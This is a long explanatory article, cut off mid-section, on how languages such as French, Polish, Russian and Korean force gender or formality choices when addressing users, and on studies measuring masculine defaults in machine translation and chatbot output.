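# How AI Assistants Should Address Users When a Language Requires a Guess About Gender or Status

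## What a language can force a speaker to say about the person addressed

An English-language app can tell any user "You are subscribed". French has no direct equivalent that suits everyone, because the participle has to match the user's gender, as in "Vous êtes abonné" for a man and "Vous êtes abonnée" for a woman. A developer who doesn't know the user's gender can write "Abonnement activé" ("Subscription enabled"), which doesn't mention the user. The example comes from Android Developers' *Personalize your app's UI with grammatical gender*, Google's guide to an Android feature that lets an app store each user's grammatical gender. Android Developers also point out that the impersonal wording changes the tone.

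AI assistants (programs such as ChatGPT that converse in ordinary language) and machine translation systems face the same choice whenever they write French. In other languages, the choice may concern social distance or rank as well as gender. A forced form is a word that, under the rules of grammar, must mark some attribute of a person. English has few forced forms, so English speakers can easily miss the problem.

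The linguist Roman Jakobson wrote in *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959) that languages differ essentially "in what they must convey and not in what they may ...". In Jakobson's example, a translator putting "I hired a worker" into Russian has to know whether the hiring was completed (*nanjal*) or not (*nanimal*), and whether the worker was a man (*rabotnika*) or a woman (*rabotnicu*). An English speaker might find a question about the worker's sex irrelevant or indiscreet, but nobody can finish the Russian sentence without the answer. The verb also has to match the speaker's gender, which Jakobson doesn't mention. Both verbs here are masculine, which is right for Jakobson as the speaker, but a woman would write *nanjala*.

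### Gender

In a language with grammatical gender, words such as adjectives, verbs or nouns change form with the gender that the language assigns to a noun or a person. This gender often has nothing to do with people, as in French, where the word for "chair" is feminine and the word for "bird" is masculine. Changing one word's form to suit another is called agreement, and it becomes awkward for a writer when the other word refers to a person whose gender the writer doesn't know.

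Languages mark gender in different places. The Hebrew word for "I", *ani*, is the same for everyone, but the verb after it changes, so a man says *ani oved* for "I work" and a woman says *ani ovedet*. Moryossef, Aharoni and Goldberg (2019), in *Filling Gender & Number Gaps in Neural Machine Translation with Black-box Context Injection*, gathered pairs like this from native speakers of ten languages. In Spanish, "I am delighted" ends in *encantado* or *encantada*. In Russian, "I wrote a message" has *napisal* or *napisala*. Russian verbs make this distinction in the past tense, while "I am writing" has a single form for everyone.

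In Hebrew and Arabic, the word for "you" depends on the gender of the person addressed. Hebrew speakers call a man *ata* and a woman *at*. In Arabic, "you" can also be an ending on another word. *The Shared Task on Gender Rewriting* (Alhafni, Habash and colleagues, 2022) gives four Arabic versions of the sentence "Really glad to know you ladies". "Glad" is *saʿid* if the speaker is a man and *saʿida* if the speaker is a woman, while "you" is *-kum* when addressing gentlemen and *-kunna* when addressing ladies. The speaker's gender and the listeners' gender vary independently, so an assistant that knows the sender's gender still needs to know the listeners' gender to write the sentence correctly.

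Most languages have no gendered pronouns. *Gender Distinctions in Independent Personal Pronouns*, Siewierska's chapter in the World Atlas of Language Structures, reports none in 254 of 378 languages. English is one of 61 that have them only in the third person singular, and 18 mark gender in the third person and also in "I", "we" or "you". Counting pronouns understates how often a writer has to choose a gender, though, because other words can mark it too. In Russian, *ja* ("I") is neutral, but a past-tense verb that follows it shows the speaker's gender.

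Turkish does not force a speaker to guess the addressee's gender. Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* that it has no gender distinctions at all, and they report that Finnish is already neutral to a considerable extent. Finnish *hän* means both "he" and "she".

Some gendered words don't indicate the person's gender. Polish *tchórz* ("coward") is masculine whoever the coward is, and Vincent, Barrault and Scarton (2022), in *Controlling Extra-Textual Attributes about Dialogue Participants*, had to compile a list of about 6,800 such nouns so that their software would not treat them as evidence of gender. Speech and writing also don't always force the same choices. French *abonné* and *abonnée* ("subscriber") sound identical, so a voice assistant can say the word without indicating gender. In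 Hebrew, speech sometimes forces a choice that writing doesn't, because ordinary spelling leaves out most vowels. Moryossef and colleagues had to allow for verbs whose written form can be read as either masculine or feminine.

### Politeness and rank

German speakers ask "Are you hungry?" as *Bist du hungrig?* or *Sind Sie hungrig?*, depending on their relationship with the person they are asking. Linguists call this choice between an informal and a formal word for "you" the T/V distinction, after Latin *tu* and *vos*. French has *tu* and *vous*, and Russian has *ty* and *vy*.

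The rules for using these pronouns are harder to learn than the words themselves. According to Helmbrecht's *Politeness Distinctions in Pronouns*, another chapter of the same atlas, German adults who are not close use *Sie* to each other, while relatives, close friends, professional colleagues and students are very likely to use *du*. Both speakers use the same pronoun, except that adults say *du* to children, who say *Sie* back. A French daughter-in-law keeps calling her mother-in-law *vous*, where a German one would say *du*. Two Germans who have agreed on *du* cannot go back to *Sie*, whereas Russians can switch to the familiar form and back within a conversation for effect.

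So the correct "you" depends on the relationship between the speaker and the addressee (the person spoken or written to, usually the user in a chat), and facts about the addressee alone can't settle it. Helmbrecht describes Brown and Gilman's influential 1960 account, in which the choice depends on the difference in power between the speakers and on their solidarity, roughly how much they belong to the same group. Both concepts were meant for pairs of people, and it is not obvious what either would mean for a person and a chatbot.

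Of the 207 languages in Helmbrecht's sample, 136 have no politeness distinction in "you" and 49 have a two-way one. (The sample leans towards Europe and East and Southeast Asia, where such distinctions are common; in a more representative subset, about three quarters have none.) Another 15 have more than two levels. Marathi, spoken in India, has one form for family and intimates, a more respectful one for people of higher status, and an extra polite *āpaṇ* for priests, teachers and very formal occasions. In the remaining seven, speakers mostly avoid "you" when being polite. Japanese, Burmese and Thai speakers use titles, kinship terms or words for a person's status instead. Vietnamese speakers often use kinship nouns such as *anh* ("elder brother") and *ông* ("grandfather"), and choosing one requires a judgment about the other person's age and gender.

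Politeness and gender also interact in European languages, and in opposite directions. *Untangling the Russian Predicate Agreement Knot* (Hahm and Wechsler, 2007) gives examples from Russian. The familiar form of "you were" is *ty byl* to a man and *ty byla* to a woman. The polite form is *vy byli* for either, because *vy* is grammatically plural and the plural past tense has no gender. A writer who uses the polite form therefore doesn't have to choose a gender for the verb, but an adjective can still require that choice. Russian has two sets of adjective endings. The short form of "happy", *sčastlivy*, works for any polite addressee, while the long form *sčastlivyj* fits only a man.

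In Polish, being polite brings gender in. The familiar *ty* has none. The polite words are *pan* to a man and *pani* to a woman, and for groups Helmbrecht, in *Datapoint Polish / Politeness Distinctions in Pronouns*, lists *panowie* (men), *panie* (women) and *państwo* (mixed). They take a verb in the third person, a construction that the title of the article *Has madam read Wilson (2016)?* imitates in English. A bartender who asks a friend "A martini for you?" can say *Dla ciebie martini?* without thinking about gender. To a customer it has to be *Dla pani martini?* or *Dla pana martini?*

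Korean honorifics, the words and endings that mark respect or relative rank, extend well beyond the word for "you". Speakers choose forms that fit their relationship with the listener and with the people they mention. Nearly every sentence requires them to choose a speech level, one of a set of verb endings that mark the relationship between speaker and addressee. *Building Korean Linguistic Resource for NLU Data Generation* (Yoon, Yoo and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from customer service in banking apps. "Who is responsible for creating an account?" can end in *damdanghamnikka* (formal and deferential), *damdanghaeyo* (polite) or *damdanghae* (casual), with no change to the content or to anything before the ending.

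### Addressing the user, writing as the user, describing the user

An assistant can address the user ("You are subscribed"), write in the user's voice (a cover letter, or a translation of "I was tired"), or describe the user to other people (a meeting summary). A language can force a choice in one of these situations but not in another, as it can with the phrase "was tired".

| Language | Addressing the user | Writing as the user | Describing the user |
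|---|---|---|---|
| English | You were tired | I was tired | **He / she** was tired |
| Turkish | **Yorgundun** (familiar) / **yorgundunuz** (polite) | Yorgundum | Yorgundu |
| German | **Du warst** / **Sie waren** müde | Ich war müde | **Er / sie** war müde |
| Hebrew | **Hayita ayef** (man) / **hayit ayefa** (woman) | Hayiti **ayef / ayefa** | **Hu haya ayef** / **hi hayta ayefa** |
| Russian (verb only) | **Ty byl / ty byla** (familiar), **vy byli** (polite) | Ja **byl / byla** | **On byl / ona byla** |
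| French | **Tu étais / vous étiez**, then **fatigué / fatiguée** | J'étais **fatigué / fatiguée** | **Il** était **fatigué** / **elle** était **fatiguée** |

English requires a choice only in the last column, where the user is the topic, and "they" is available there. Turkish requires one only in the first, where the user is the addressee. That choice is about formality, since Turkish has a polite "you" (*siz*) but does not distinguish "he" from "she". In German, this sentence requires a choice of formality when the user is the addressee and of gender when the user is the topic. It requires neither when the user is the supposed author, but other sentences can require gender. To write "I am a teacher" for a German user, the assistant must choose between *Lehrer* and *Lehrerin*.

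A drafted message often requires guesses about both its sender and its recipient. Vincent and colleagues give an English sentence with 18 equally plausible Polish translations, which differ by the speaker's gender, the gender and number of the people addressed, and formality. Other sentences depend on fewer of these details. For example, "You need to leave", said informally to several people, is *Musicie wyjść* whatever their gender.

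### What the assistant knows, and what it can do

Sometimes the assistant doesn't have to guess. The user may have stated the relevant fact ("I'm her mother"), or a device or service may hold a declared preference, meaning a form of address that the user has chosen. The user's own grammar is often nearly as informative. Someone who writes "I didn't go" in Polish must use either the feminine *poszłam* or the masculine *poszedłem*, as Vincent (2021) points out in *Towards Personalised and Document-level Machine Translation of Dialogue*. But the same person asking in English for a Polish translation gives no such sign. A name is weaker evidence. Quite often the assistant has no evidence at all, as when a first message arrives in English from an account with no name. Evidence about the user also reveals little about the recipient of an email, and knowing someone's gender doesn't settle whether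 to use *tu* or *vous*.

When an assistant doesn't know the user's gender or status, it has five possible responses. The first is to infer the form from evidence about that particular person, such as writing *abonnée* (the feminine form of "subscriber" in French) because the account holder is named Marie. The second is to use a default, the same form for everyone about whom it lacks the information. In many gendered languages the traditional default is the masculine generic, which uses a masculine form for a mixed group or for a person whose gender is unknown or irrelevant. Spanish, for example, uses the masculine for a group of ten women and one man. It can be impossible for a user to tell an inference from a default, because a woman who reads the masculine *abonné* cannot know whether the system took her for a man or writes that to everyone.

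Neutral rewording means phrasing a sentence so that it needs no forced form, as in "Abonnement activé". It need not be impersonal or curt. For example, Polish *Proszę wejść* ("Please come in") is polite and doesn't indicate the gender or number of the people addressed.

The assistant can also offer more than one version and let the user pick. Vincent and colleagues suggest this for translation systems that have no information about the speakers. Jakobson had earlier described a spoken equivalent for translating "She has brothers" into a language with separate forms for "two brothers" and "more than two". The translator can say that she has either two or more than two, leaving the decision to the listener.

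Finally, an assistant can ask which form the user prefers, but asking also means addressing the user. In French, "Which form do you prefer?" is either *Quelle forme préfères-tu ?* or *Quelle forme préférez-vous ?*, so an assistant that asks about gender this way has already chosen a level of formality. The polite Polish question would normally contain *pan* or *pani*, which already assumes the user's gender, though *Proszę wybrać* ("Please choose") avoids both words.

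Misgendering is using a form that conflicts with a person's gender. A separate error, the gender assumption, is assigning a gender to someone when the context gives none. Sitaram and colleagues score gender assumptions separately from mistakes about a gender that the context specifies. An assistant that writes *abonné* to an unknown user who happens to be a man has made a gender assumption but has not misgendered him. Sitaram and colleagues also treat it as misgendering when a system uses neutral language for a person despite having access to that person's gendered pronouns, so neutral wording is not always safe.

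Vincent and colleagues note that Polish grammar offers only masculine and feminine forms in the first and second person, with no alternative for people who identify as neither. Even an assistant that knows a user identifies as neither has no ready-made past-tense form for that user's "I was".

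## Which gender machine translation chooses when the source gives none

Any English speaker can say "I am happy," but the Italian sentence must end in *contento* for a man or *contenta* for a woman. A translation system given only the English sentence has no evidence of the speaker's gender, so it supplies the ending itself. One translation reveals little about how the system chooses, but a researcher can translate a thousand sentences, changing one word at a time, and count the endings.

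The best-known early example comes from Turkish, where *o* can mean "he" or "she". Google Translate turned *o bir doktor* into "he is a doctor" and *o bir hemşire* into "she is a nurse". In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) trace criticism of such choices further back, to 2014, when Londa Schiebinger pointed out that translation tools often defaulted to masculine pronouns.

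In 2019, Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer published WinoMT, a large-scale test with 3,888 English sentences such as "The developer visited the hairdresser because he needed to cut his hair". A system translates them into a language with grammatical gender, and a program checks whether the job title's gender matches the pronoun. All the systems in the 2019 study showed bias, according to *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025). That paper adapted the test to translation from German, and most systems still made biased errors even though German job titles usually show the person's gender.

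In the original WinoMT, the pronoun shows the developer's gender, so a wrong ending is a mistake rather than a default. To study defaults, researchers have replaced "he" and "she" with "they", or written sentences that leave the gender open in some other way.

### How often unspecified people become men

In *ConGA*, Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026) tagged each mention of a person in English sentences from TED talks as masculine, feminine or ambiguous. They compared Italian translations of the sentences by mBART, an older translation model, and TowerInstruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters and extra training in translation. TowerInstruct made 215 ambiguous mentions masculine and 35 feminine (86% masculine), while mBART made 221 masculine and 29 feminine (88% masculine). One limitation is that a single linguist did all the tagging.

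The translations left many ambiguous people without a gender. The English text has 909 ambiguous tags, far more than the 250 gendered results from each system. Italian usually drops subject pronouns, so a sentence with no gendered adjective, article or participle doesn't force a choice. When the English made the gender clear, most errors turned feminine references masculine. TowerInstruct made eight of these errors and none in reverse, while mBART made 25 and two in reverse.

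Both systems are small by current standards, but the pattern extends to large general-purpose models, at least those of 2025. In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) tested systems including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Google Translate on 1,827 Basque sentences about people's occupations. Basque has no grammatical gender or gendered pronouns, while the target languages, Spanish and French, usually require a masculine or feminine article or noun. They found a systematic preference for the masculine across the systems.

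Some writers in French use a third option, inclusive forms such as *iel* (a blend of "he" and "she") and *un.e* (both forms of "a"). In *FairTranslate*, Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre (2025) asked four open models to translate 806 English sentences for which the reference translation used such forms. By default, Gemma2-2B produced them in five sentences, Llama 3.1-8B in one, and Mistral-7B and Llama 3.3-70B in none. Adding a description of the forms and an instruction to translate without gender bias raised the count to 86 for Llama 3.3-70B, the best result, or about a tenth of the sentences.

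In the opposite direction, from a genderless language into English, the system has to choose a pronoun whose gender the source doesn't give. *Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) presents 3,950 test items in Persian, Indonesian, Finnish, Turkish, Estonian and Azerbaijani. Most mention a man and a woman and then use a pronoun that could refer to either. For example, the Turkish *Sally ve Adam rakip. O daha hızlı koşuyor* means that Sally and Adam are rivals and that one of them runs faster. Google Translate, GPT-4 and two open translation models all translated the second sentence as "He runs faster".

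In 1,593 of the items, like the one about Sally and Adam, a stereotype could influence the choice of pronoun. Another 790 leave the pronoun open but involve no obvious stereotype, and the remaining 1,567 contain a clue that determines it.

| Type of item | System | "He" | "She" | "They" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, with a possible stereotype | Google Translate | 75% | 19% | 1% |
| Open, with a possible stereotype | GPT-4 | 60% | 22% | 13% |
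| Open, no obvious stereotype | Google Translate | 68% | 29% | Under 1% |
| Open, no obvious stereotype | GPT-4 | 50% | 32% | 14% |

The test used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613), so that model's figures are mainly of historical interest. The differences between topics are more informative. Google Translate chose "he" over "she" by about 6:1 in sentences about leadership, but by less than 3:1 in sentences about traits that people associate with women. GPT-4's ratio fell from about 4:1 to about 1.5:1. A fixed masculine default would have given the same ratio for every topic, so the test partly measures a response to stereotypes.

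GPT-4 also chose the right pronoun in 89% of the items that contained a clue. In one, "Isabella loves sports and Ali loves music" comes before a pronoun for the person who wants to be a professional athlete. The study's overall accuracy scores are harder to interpret, because for open items Zahraei and Emami accept "one" ("One runs faster") and reject "they", which they consider ambiguous between one person and several. Few English speakers would write "one" there. Zahraei and Emami retrained mBART to do so, and it then used a neutral pronoun in 93% of the stereotype items in the test set, but its translations became slightly worse in general.

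### Confident translations of ambiguous sentences

A user normally sees only one translation, but the system assigns probabilities to many. If it writes *el mecánico* ("the mechanic", masculine), the feminine *la mecánica* may have been almost as likely or practically impossible. A developer might want the software to detect doubtful cases and then ask the user or offer both versions, as some products do. The developer can use the probabilities to find those cases only if the system is uncertain between the two forms.

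Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, therefore sampled 128 translations of each WinoMT sentence from the system's probabilities and measured how much they varied, using a form of entropy. Ordinary entropy is the average of −log *p*(*y*) over the possible translations *y*, where *p*(*y*) is the probability of *y*. It is zero if the system always gives the same translation. Their version replaces *p*(*y*) with the average similarity between *y* and the other translations, so two close paraphrases add little to the measured variety.

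They then compare the entropy *H* of sentences with "he" or "she" to that of otherwise identical sentences with "they":

Δ*H* = (*H*(clear) − *H*(ambiguous)) / ½(*H*(clear) + *H*(ambiguous))

An unbiased system's output should vary more when the source leaves gender open, which makes Δ*H* negative. Two translation systems, OPUS-MT and M2M100, met this standard in Ukrainian and Russian but failed it in Spanish and French. OPUS-MT's translations into French had an average entropy of 1.79 for clear sentences and 1.43 for ambiguous ones. Both systems translate better into Spanish and French than into Ukrainian and Russian, so overall translation quality doesn't indicate whether a system is more uncertain about ambiguous sentences than clear ones.

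A sentence that makes gender clear can produce more varied translations than one that leaves it unclear. Given "The mechanic called to inform someone that they had completed the repair", OPUS-MT made the mechanic masculine in every sample in all four languages. With "she" in place of "they", the mechanic was feminine in 43 of the 128 Spanish translations and 72 of the 128 Ukrainian ones. The samples split because "she" conflicted with the stereotype that mechanics are men, while "they" did not.

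Staliūnaitė and colleagues also tried a debiasing method that removes gender associations from the system's internal representation of job titles. In Ukrainian, the mechanic was then feminine in every sample with "she", which was an improvement, but also in every sample with "they". For "they", the method had replaced one unjustified certainty with another, though a test that only rewarded feminine forms would have counted this as progress. The entropy measure also responds to variation in wording that has nothing to do with gender. Comparing sentences that differ in one pronoun reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

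### Better use of context, with the same default

If a system writes *la bibliotecaria* for a librarian whom the English calls "she", it may have used the pronoun, or it may translate every librarian that way. To find out which, Manna and colleagues use pairs of sentences that differ only in "he" or "she" and give credit only if both translations are right, a measure they call minimal pair accuracy. To find the system's default, they use a version with "they" and count how many of the gendered job titles are masculine, which they call prior bias.

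In March 2026, Manna and colleagues reported encouraging results from a comparison of Llama 2, a general-purpose model, with TowerInstruct, which other developers had built from Llama 2 and trained on translation tasks. In Italian, accuracy on pairs was 13% for Llama 2 and 37% for TowerInstruct, and the masculine share in the "they" sentences was 85% for Llama 2 and 75% for TowerInstruct. Training that taught the model to use context also seemed to weaken its masculine default.

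In November, the same group qualified that finding in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026), which added a second family of models and three more languages. The table gives the range across Italian, Spanish, French and German.

| Model | Both sentences of a pair right | Masculine with "they" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (general) | 13–20% | 81–87% |
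| TowerInstruct (translation, from Llama 2) | 33–47% | 73–78% |
| Gemma 2 (general) | 10–24% | 84–87% |
| GemmaX2 (translation, from Gemma 2) | 43–72% | 69–78% |
| TowerPlus (translation, from Gemma 2) | 64–87% | 89–93% |

Of the five models, TowerPlus is the best at using a pronoun to choose the right gender, but also the most likely to use the masculine when there is no pronoun. Translation training improved the use of context in every case, but it weakened the masculine default in only some models.

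To find out how a model manages both, the November study intervened in its internal workings. Models of this kind contain hundreds of attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier words to the word the model is about to write. The experiment had four steps:

1. For sentence pairs that a model already translated correctly, the researchers ranked its heads by how much attention they paid to "he" or "she" while the model wrote the job title and its article.
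2. They switched off the highest-ranked heads, one more at a time up to 20, by setting their output to zero.
3. After each step they compared the probabilities of the masculine and the feminine article, such as Italian *il* and *la*, because the article is where the model first commits to a gender. German dropped out here, as its articles are ambiguous between genders in some grammatical cases.
4. They repeated the procedure with randomly chosen heads, to check that any effect didn't come from general damage.

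Switching an attention head off shows whether the translation depends on it, whereas attention alone would only show that the head is active when the model handles the pronoun.

Switching off four of TowerInstruct's 1,024 attention heads changed 74% of the correct feminine articles in Italian to masculine and 10% of the correct masculine ones to feminine. TowerPlus was less affected. Switching off seven of its 672 heads changed 27% of the feminine articles and under 1% of the masculine ones. Switching off random heads had almost no effect. Manna and colleagues interpret this as a correction mechanism, in which the model writes the masculine unless a few heads supply evidence for the feminine.

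The experiment covers only sentences with a clear gender that the model got right, so it doesn't show directly what happens inside a model when the source is ambiguous. The evidence for that case is the table above. The information may also travel by routes other than the heads the experiment found, and masculine pronouns could work through components that this ranking misses.

The default is not always masculine. In the November paper's first example, from July 2026, ChatGPT translated "housekeeper" as the feminine *la governante* in the sentence "The cook prepared a soup for the housekeeper because he helped clean the room." It used the same word when "she" replaced "he". One example can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a widely used chatbot still made this kind of error in mid-2026.

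### What it costs to correct the ending

Until recently, nearly all this research counted words and did not study the people who correct the translations. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) looked at 105 earlier papers on gender in machine translation and found that only 24 involved human participants in the assessment, mostly as judges of the output. They therefore measured the work of correcting translations. Their 88 participants, professional translators and one group of high-school students, edited Google Translate's output from English. Each sample had 250 sentences. For each sentence, one participant corrected the translation to refer to a woman and a different participant corrected it to refer to a man.

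| Sample | Time for feminine (h:min) | Time for masculine (h:min) | Sentences changed, feminine / masculine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender clear in the English | 2:58 | 2:11 | 142 / 83 |
| Italian, ambiguous "I" | 2:33 | 1:27 | 226 / 58 |
| Italian, other ambiguous people | 2:38 | 0:57 | 243 / 70 |
| Spanish, other ambiguous people | 2:13 | 1:13 | 242 / 93 |
| German, other ambiguous people | 2:12 | 0:30 | 228 / 40 |
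| Italian, other ambiguous people (students) | 2:08 | 0:29 | 242 / 38 |

On average, the feminine versions took a little over twice as long to edit as the masculine ones. Even where the English made the gender clear, they took about a third longer. The students' figures may best isolate the gender problem, because the students changed little besides gendered words, while the professionals also improved other things.

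Savoldi and colleagues used typical industry rates to estimate the cost of the editing that professionals did on the Italian samples. A translator who charges by the amount of editing would charge €203 for a text of about 5,600 words in the feminine and €177 in the masculine. A translator who charges by the word would charge €177 for either and do the extra work on the feminine version unpaid. The usual automatic scores for gender bias correlated only weakly (about −0.2) with the time and edits people needed, so a better score doesn't reliably mean less work for users.

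Every sentence in the study contained at least one gendered reference to a person, as biographies and CVs often do, so ordinary text would show a smaller gap. The participants were also following instructions about strangers' gender rather than correcting texts about themselves. The study used one system and doesn't seem to have been repeated with a newer one. The size of the gap today is therefore unknown, but the masculine preference that caused it also appears in the 2026 tests.

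### Is the masculine a guess or a rule?

One defence of these systems is that *le mécanicien* is a masculine generic, not a guess that the mechanic is a man. A careful human translator might also write it. Jourdan and colleagues reject this view. They link the masculine default partly to the French tradition of treating the masculine as neutral, which the Académie française supports.

Russian provides the strongest argument for defaulting to the masculine. The usual word for a doctor, *vrač*, is masculine, and speakers use it even for a woman because the feminine *vračixa* sounds rude. Staliūnaitė and colleagues had to mark such nouns separately in their data. A translation system that chose the feminine noun for half of all doctors of unspecified gender would be more balanced but would write worse Russian.

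This does change how to read the percentages. Rescigno and colleagues decided in advance not to count any masculine form as neutral, and the tests with "they" follow the same rule. A score of 90% masculine therefore doesn't mean that the system interpreted 90% of the people as men. The experiment with attention heads can't show which explanation is right either, because a model could default to the masculine once the evidence for a woman disappeared, whether it had learned the grammatical convention or had only seen more text about men.

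But these systems don't follow the rule consistently. ChatGPT made the housekeeper feminine, and no convention makes the feminine neutral for housekeepers. The rule also can't explain "He runs faster". Sally is a woman and Adam a man, so an English reader will take "he" to mean Adam, and the translation has added a fact about who is faster. Where the English has "she" and the Italian job title is masculine, the convention doesn't apply and the translation is plainly wrong.

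The defence is also weakest where the text is about a particular person. A masculine *cliente* would be unremarkable in an Italian translation of "A customer must show a ticket", which refers to nobody in particular. But a woman who translates "I am happy" to describe herself and gets *sono contento* can't use it, whatever principle produced the ending. Savoldi and colleagues measured the extra work this makes for women without having to decide whether the system had guessed.

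### From "the doctor" to "you" and "I"

Most of this evidence concerns people described in the third person by job title, and much of the bias comes from the job. A sentence like "You were tired" mentions no job, so the findings about occupational stereotypes don't transfer directly. Other content can have a similar effect in first-person sentences, and a benchmark called EuroGEST tests for this.

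The general masculine preference seems to carry over better. In the sample with ambiguous "I", editors had to change 226 of 250 Italian sentences to make the speaker a woman and 58 to make the speaker a man. Some of those changes will have been unrelated to gender, but that would apply to both versions. This is the most direct evidence here about text in the user's own voice, but it comes from one system and one language.

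There is less evidence about "you". Rescigno and colleagues tag both "I" and "you" as ambiguous but don't report separate counts for them. In one of their examples, TowerInstruct translated "you're still dry, you're just being nice" with a feminine word for "dry", *asciutta*, and a masculine phrase for "being nice", *facendo il bravo*. The translation gives the same person two genders in one sentence, which doesn't fit a consistent guess or a consistent rule.

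How often a sentence requires a gendered form also differs. The article and noun show the gender of most people described by job title, while the Italian for "you are sensitive" (*sei sensibile*) is the same for everyone. The 86% masculine rate among gendered results therefore can't be applied to every sentence in which an assistant says "you". Someone would first have to count how many of those sentences need a gendered word.

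English writers can also use "they" to leave a third person's gender open, but "I" and "you" are the same for everyone, so a translator can't tell from those words whether the writer wants a neutral form or never thought about it.

A chat assistant has an advantage over the translation systems in these tests because it may have earlier messages to draw on and can word its own replies to avoid marking gender. The improvements in minimal pair accuracy suggest that models can learn to use a clue, but the clue in those tests was a pronoun in the same sentence. None of these studies tests the harder case, in which the clue is a feminine verb that the user wrote several messages earlier.

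A woman will probably notice at once if an assistant addresses her in the masculine in her own language. But if she asks it to translate her cover letter into a language she can't read, she can't tell that the letter describes her as a man, and the employer may be the first to notice.

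## Masculine defaults in chatbots' French, German and Polish

A chatbot answering a question in French has more freedom in its wording than a translation system, which has to follow the source sentence. For a mixed group of students, it can use the masculine generic *les étudiants*, name both genders (*les étudiants et les étudiantes*), or use a wording that avoids the choice. *Man Made Language Models?* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025) measured how often six models used masculine generics when answering everyday requests in French. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 3. All date from 2024 or early 2025, and most were their makers' smaller, cheaper versions.

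### How the French study counted

A program needs a list of nouns that refer to people to find masculine generics. The only existing French database had 1,107 entries, so Doyen and Todirascu added nouns from two dictionaries, Wikidata and a collection of masculine and feminine pairs. Some candidates were doubtful, such as *distributeur*, which can mean a person who distributes things or a vending machine. The researchers trained three classifiers to recognise nouns for humans and kept a doubtful noun only if all three accepted it. The final list has 16,652 nouns.

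The instructions came from four collections of requests with answers. French Wikipedia users wrote one collection, contributors to a project called Open Assistant wrote another, and language models generated or translated most of the other two. Doyen and Todirascu needed instructions that weren't about a particular person, because a masculine noun for a known man isn't generic. They therefore removed any instruction that contained a name, the word *qui* ("who"), or a noun for a person after a word like *mon* ("my") or *ce* ("this").

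The remaining instructions were used in two experiments. The first used 10,000 instructions with no masculine generic, such as "Can goldfish survive in mint syrup?" The second used 4,556 that contained one, such as *Quelles sont les conditions pour devenir sauveteur ?* ("What are the requirements to become a lifeguard?"), where *sauveteur* is masculine.

A program then searched the answers for nouns on the list, and GPT-4o mini classified whether each noun referred to a person in its sentence, since a word like *facteur* can mean "postman" or "factor". It agreed well with two human annotators on a sample of 2,013 nouns. The program also searched for two kinds of gender-fair wording. Inclusive forms show more than one gender or use a new pronoun, as in *il ou elle* ("he or she"), *auteur·ice* ("author") and *iel*. Neutral nouns, such as *personne* and *individu*, stay the same whatever the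 person's gender.

The table gives the share of answers that contained a masculine generic.

| Who wrote the answers | No masculine generic in the request: all answers | No masculine generic in the request: answers that mention people | Masculine generic in the request: all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 30% | 74% | 81% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 28% | 72% | 85% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28% | 76% | 75% |
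| Llama 3 8B | 27% | 72% | 72% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27% | 69% | 79% |
| Ministral 8B | 27% | 76% | 80% |
| French Wikipedia users | 31% | 73% | – |
| Open Assistant contributors | 23% | 74% | – |

The models' average was 27.6% in the first experiment and 78.6% in the second. The first figure is low mainly because answers on topics such as goldfish don't need to mention people. Answers that did mention people contained a masculine generic about three quarters of the time, whether a chatbot or a human wrote them. Doyen and Todirascu still find the result worrying, because psycholinguistic experiments suggest that readers of masculine generics tend to think of men.

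Part of the jump in the second experiment is unavoidable, since someone who asks how to become a *sauveteur* will get an answer about *sauveteurs*. But the rest of the wording shifted too. Masculine generics rose from 54–59% of all nouns counted as referring to people to 77–80%, while neutral nouns fell from 15–18% to 5–9%. The study didn't test whether users who write in inclusive French get inclusive French back.

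I would not read much into the exact percentages.

Among the words the program counted most often in the second experiment were *homme* ("man"), 3,589 times, and *monsieur*, 1,667 times, which usually do refer to men. Doyen and Todirascu also discarded answers that seemed to be about a specific man, so the models' scores come from different sets of answers. In the first experiment, this left 7,221 of Claude's 10,000 answers but only 3,432 of Mistral Small's.

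### One inclusive form that works and one that doesn't

In the first experiment, every model used inclusive forms in under 1% of its answers. In the second, the highest rate was 2.1%, for Llama.

In an answer about social media, Gemini correctly used a dotted form when it warned against comparing oneself with the idealised lives of *autres utilisateur·ices* ("other users"). The masculine plural is *utilisateurs* and the feminine is *utilisatrices*. The dot joins the end of the feminine to the masculine, so readers can recognise both. *Autres* is the same in both genders, so it did not have to change.

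Llama was less successful when a user asked for a letter to a teacher. The letter began *Cher/e Monsieur(e)*. *Cher/e* is a reasonable way to combine *cher* and *chère* ("dear"), but *Monsieure* isn't a word. The feminine counterpart of *Monsieur* is *Madame*. Llama made the same mistake in a vocabulary list for beginners, where it gave *mari(e)* for "husband/wife", although the French for "wife" is *femme*. A learner might miss these mistakes, which a fluent user would easily correct.

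The vocabulary list opened with *Je serais ravi* ("I would be delighted"), in which the chatbot described itself in the masculine. The study didn't count this because its program looked for nouns, and *ravi* is an adjective. The program would also miss *Vous êtes prêt* ("You are ready") addressed to a woman. The 27.6% is a rate of masculine nouns for people in general, so it doesn't measure how often a chatbot addresses a woman as a man.

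### German: a strong preference for "men", but accurate pronouns

In *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs*, Bartl, Murphy and Leavy (2025) tested whether inclusive nouns make Leo Mistral 7B, a German model with 7 billion parameters, less likely to refer to men. They adapted pairs of sentences from a French experiment on human readers. The first sentence introduces a group, such as vets waiting on some steps, using one of eight forms of the noun, including the masculine *Tierärzte*, the feminine *Tierärztinnen*, both together, and *Tierärzt\*innen*, where the asterisk is meant to include non-binary people. The second sentence says that some men, women or people were in a good mood. They measured how probable each of those three words was in the model.

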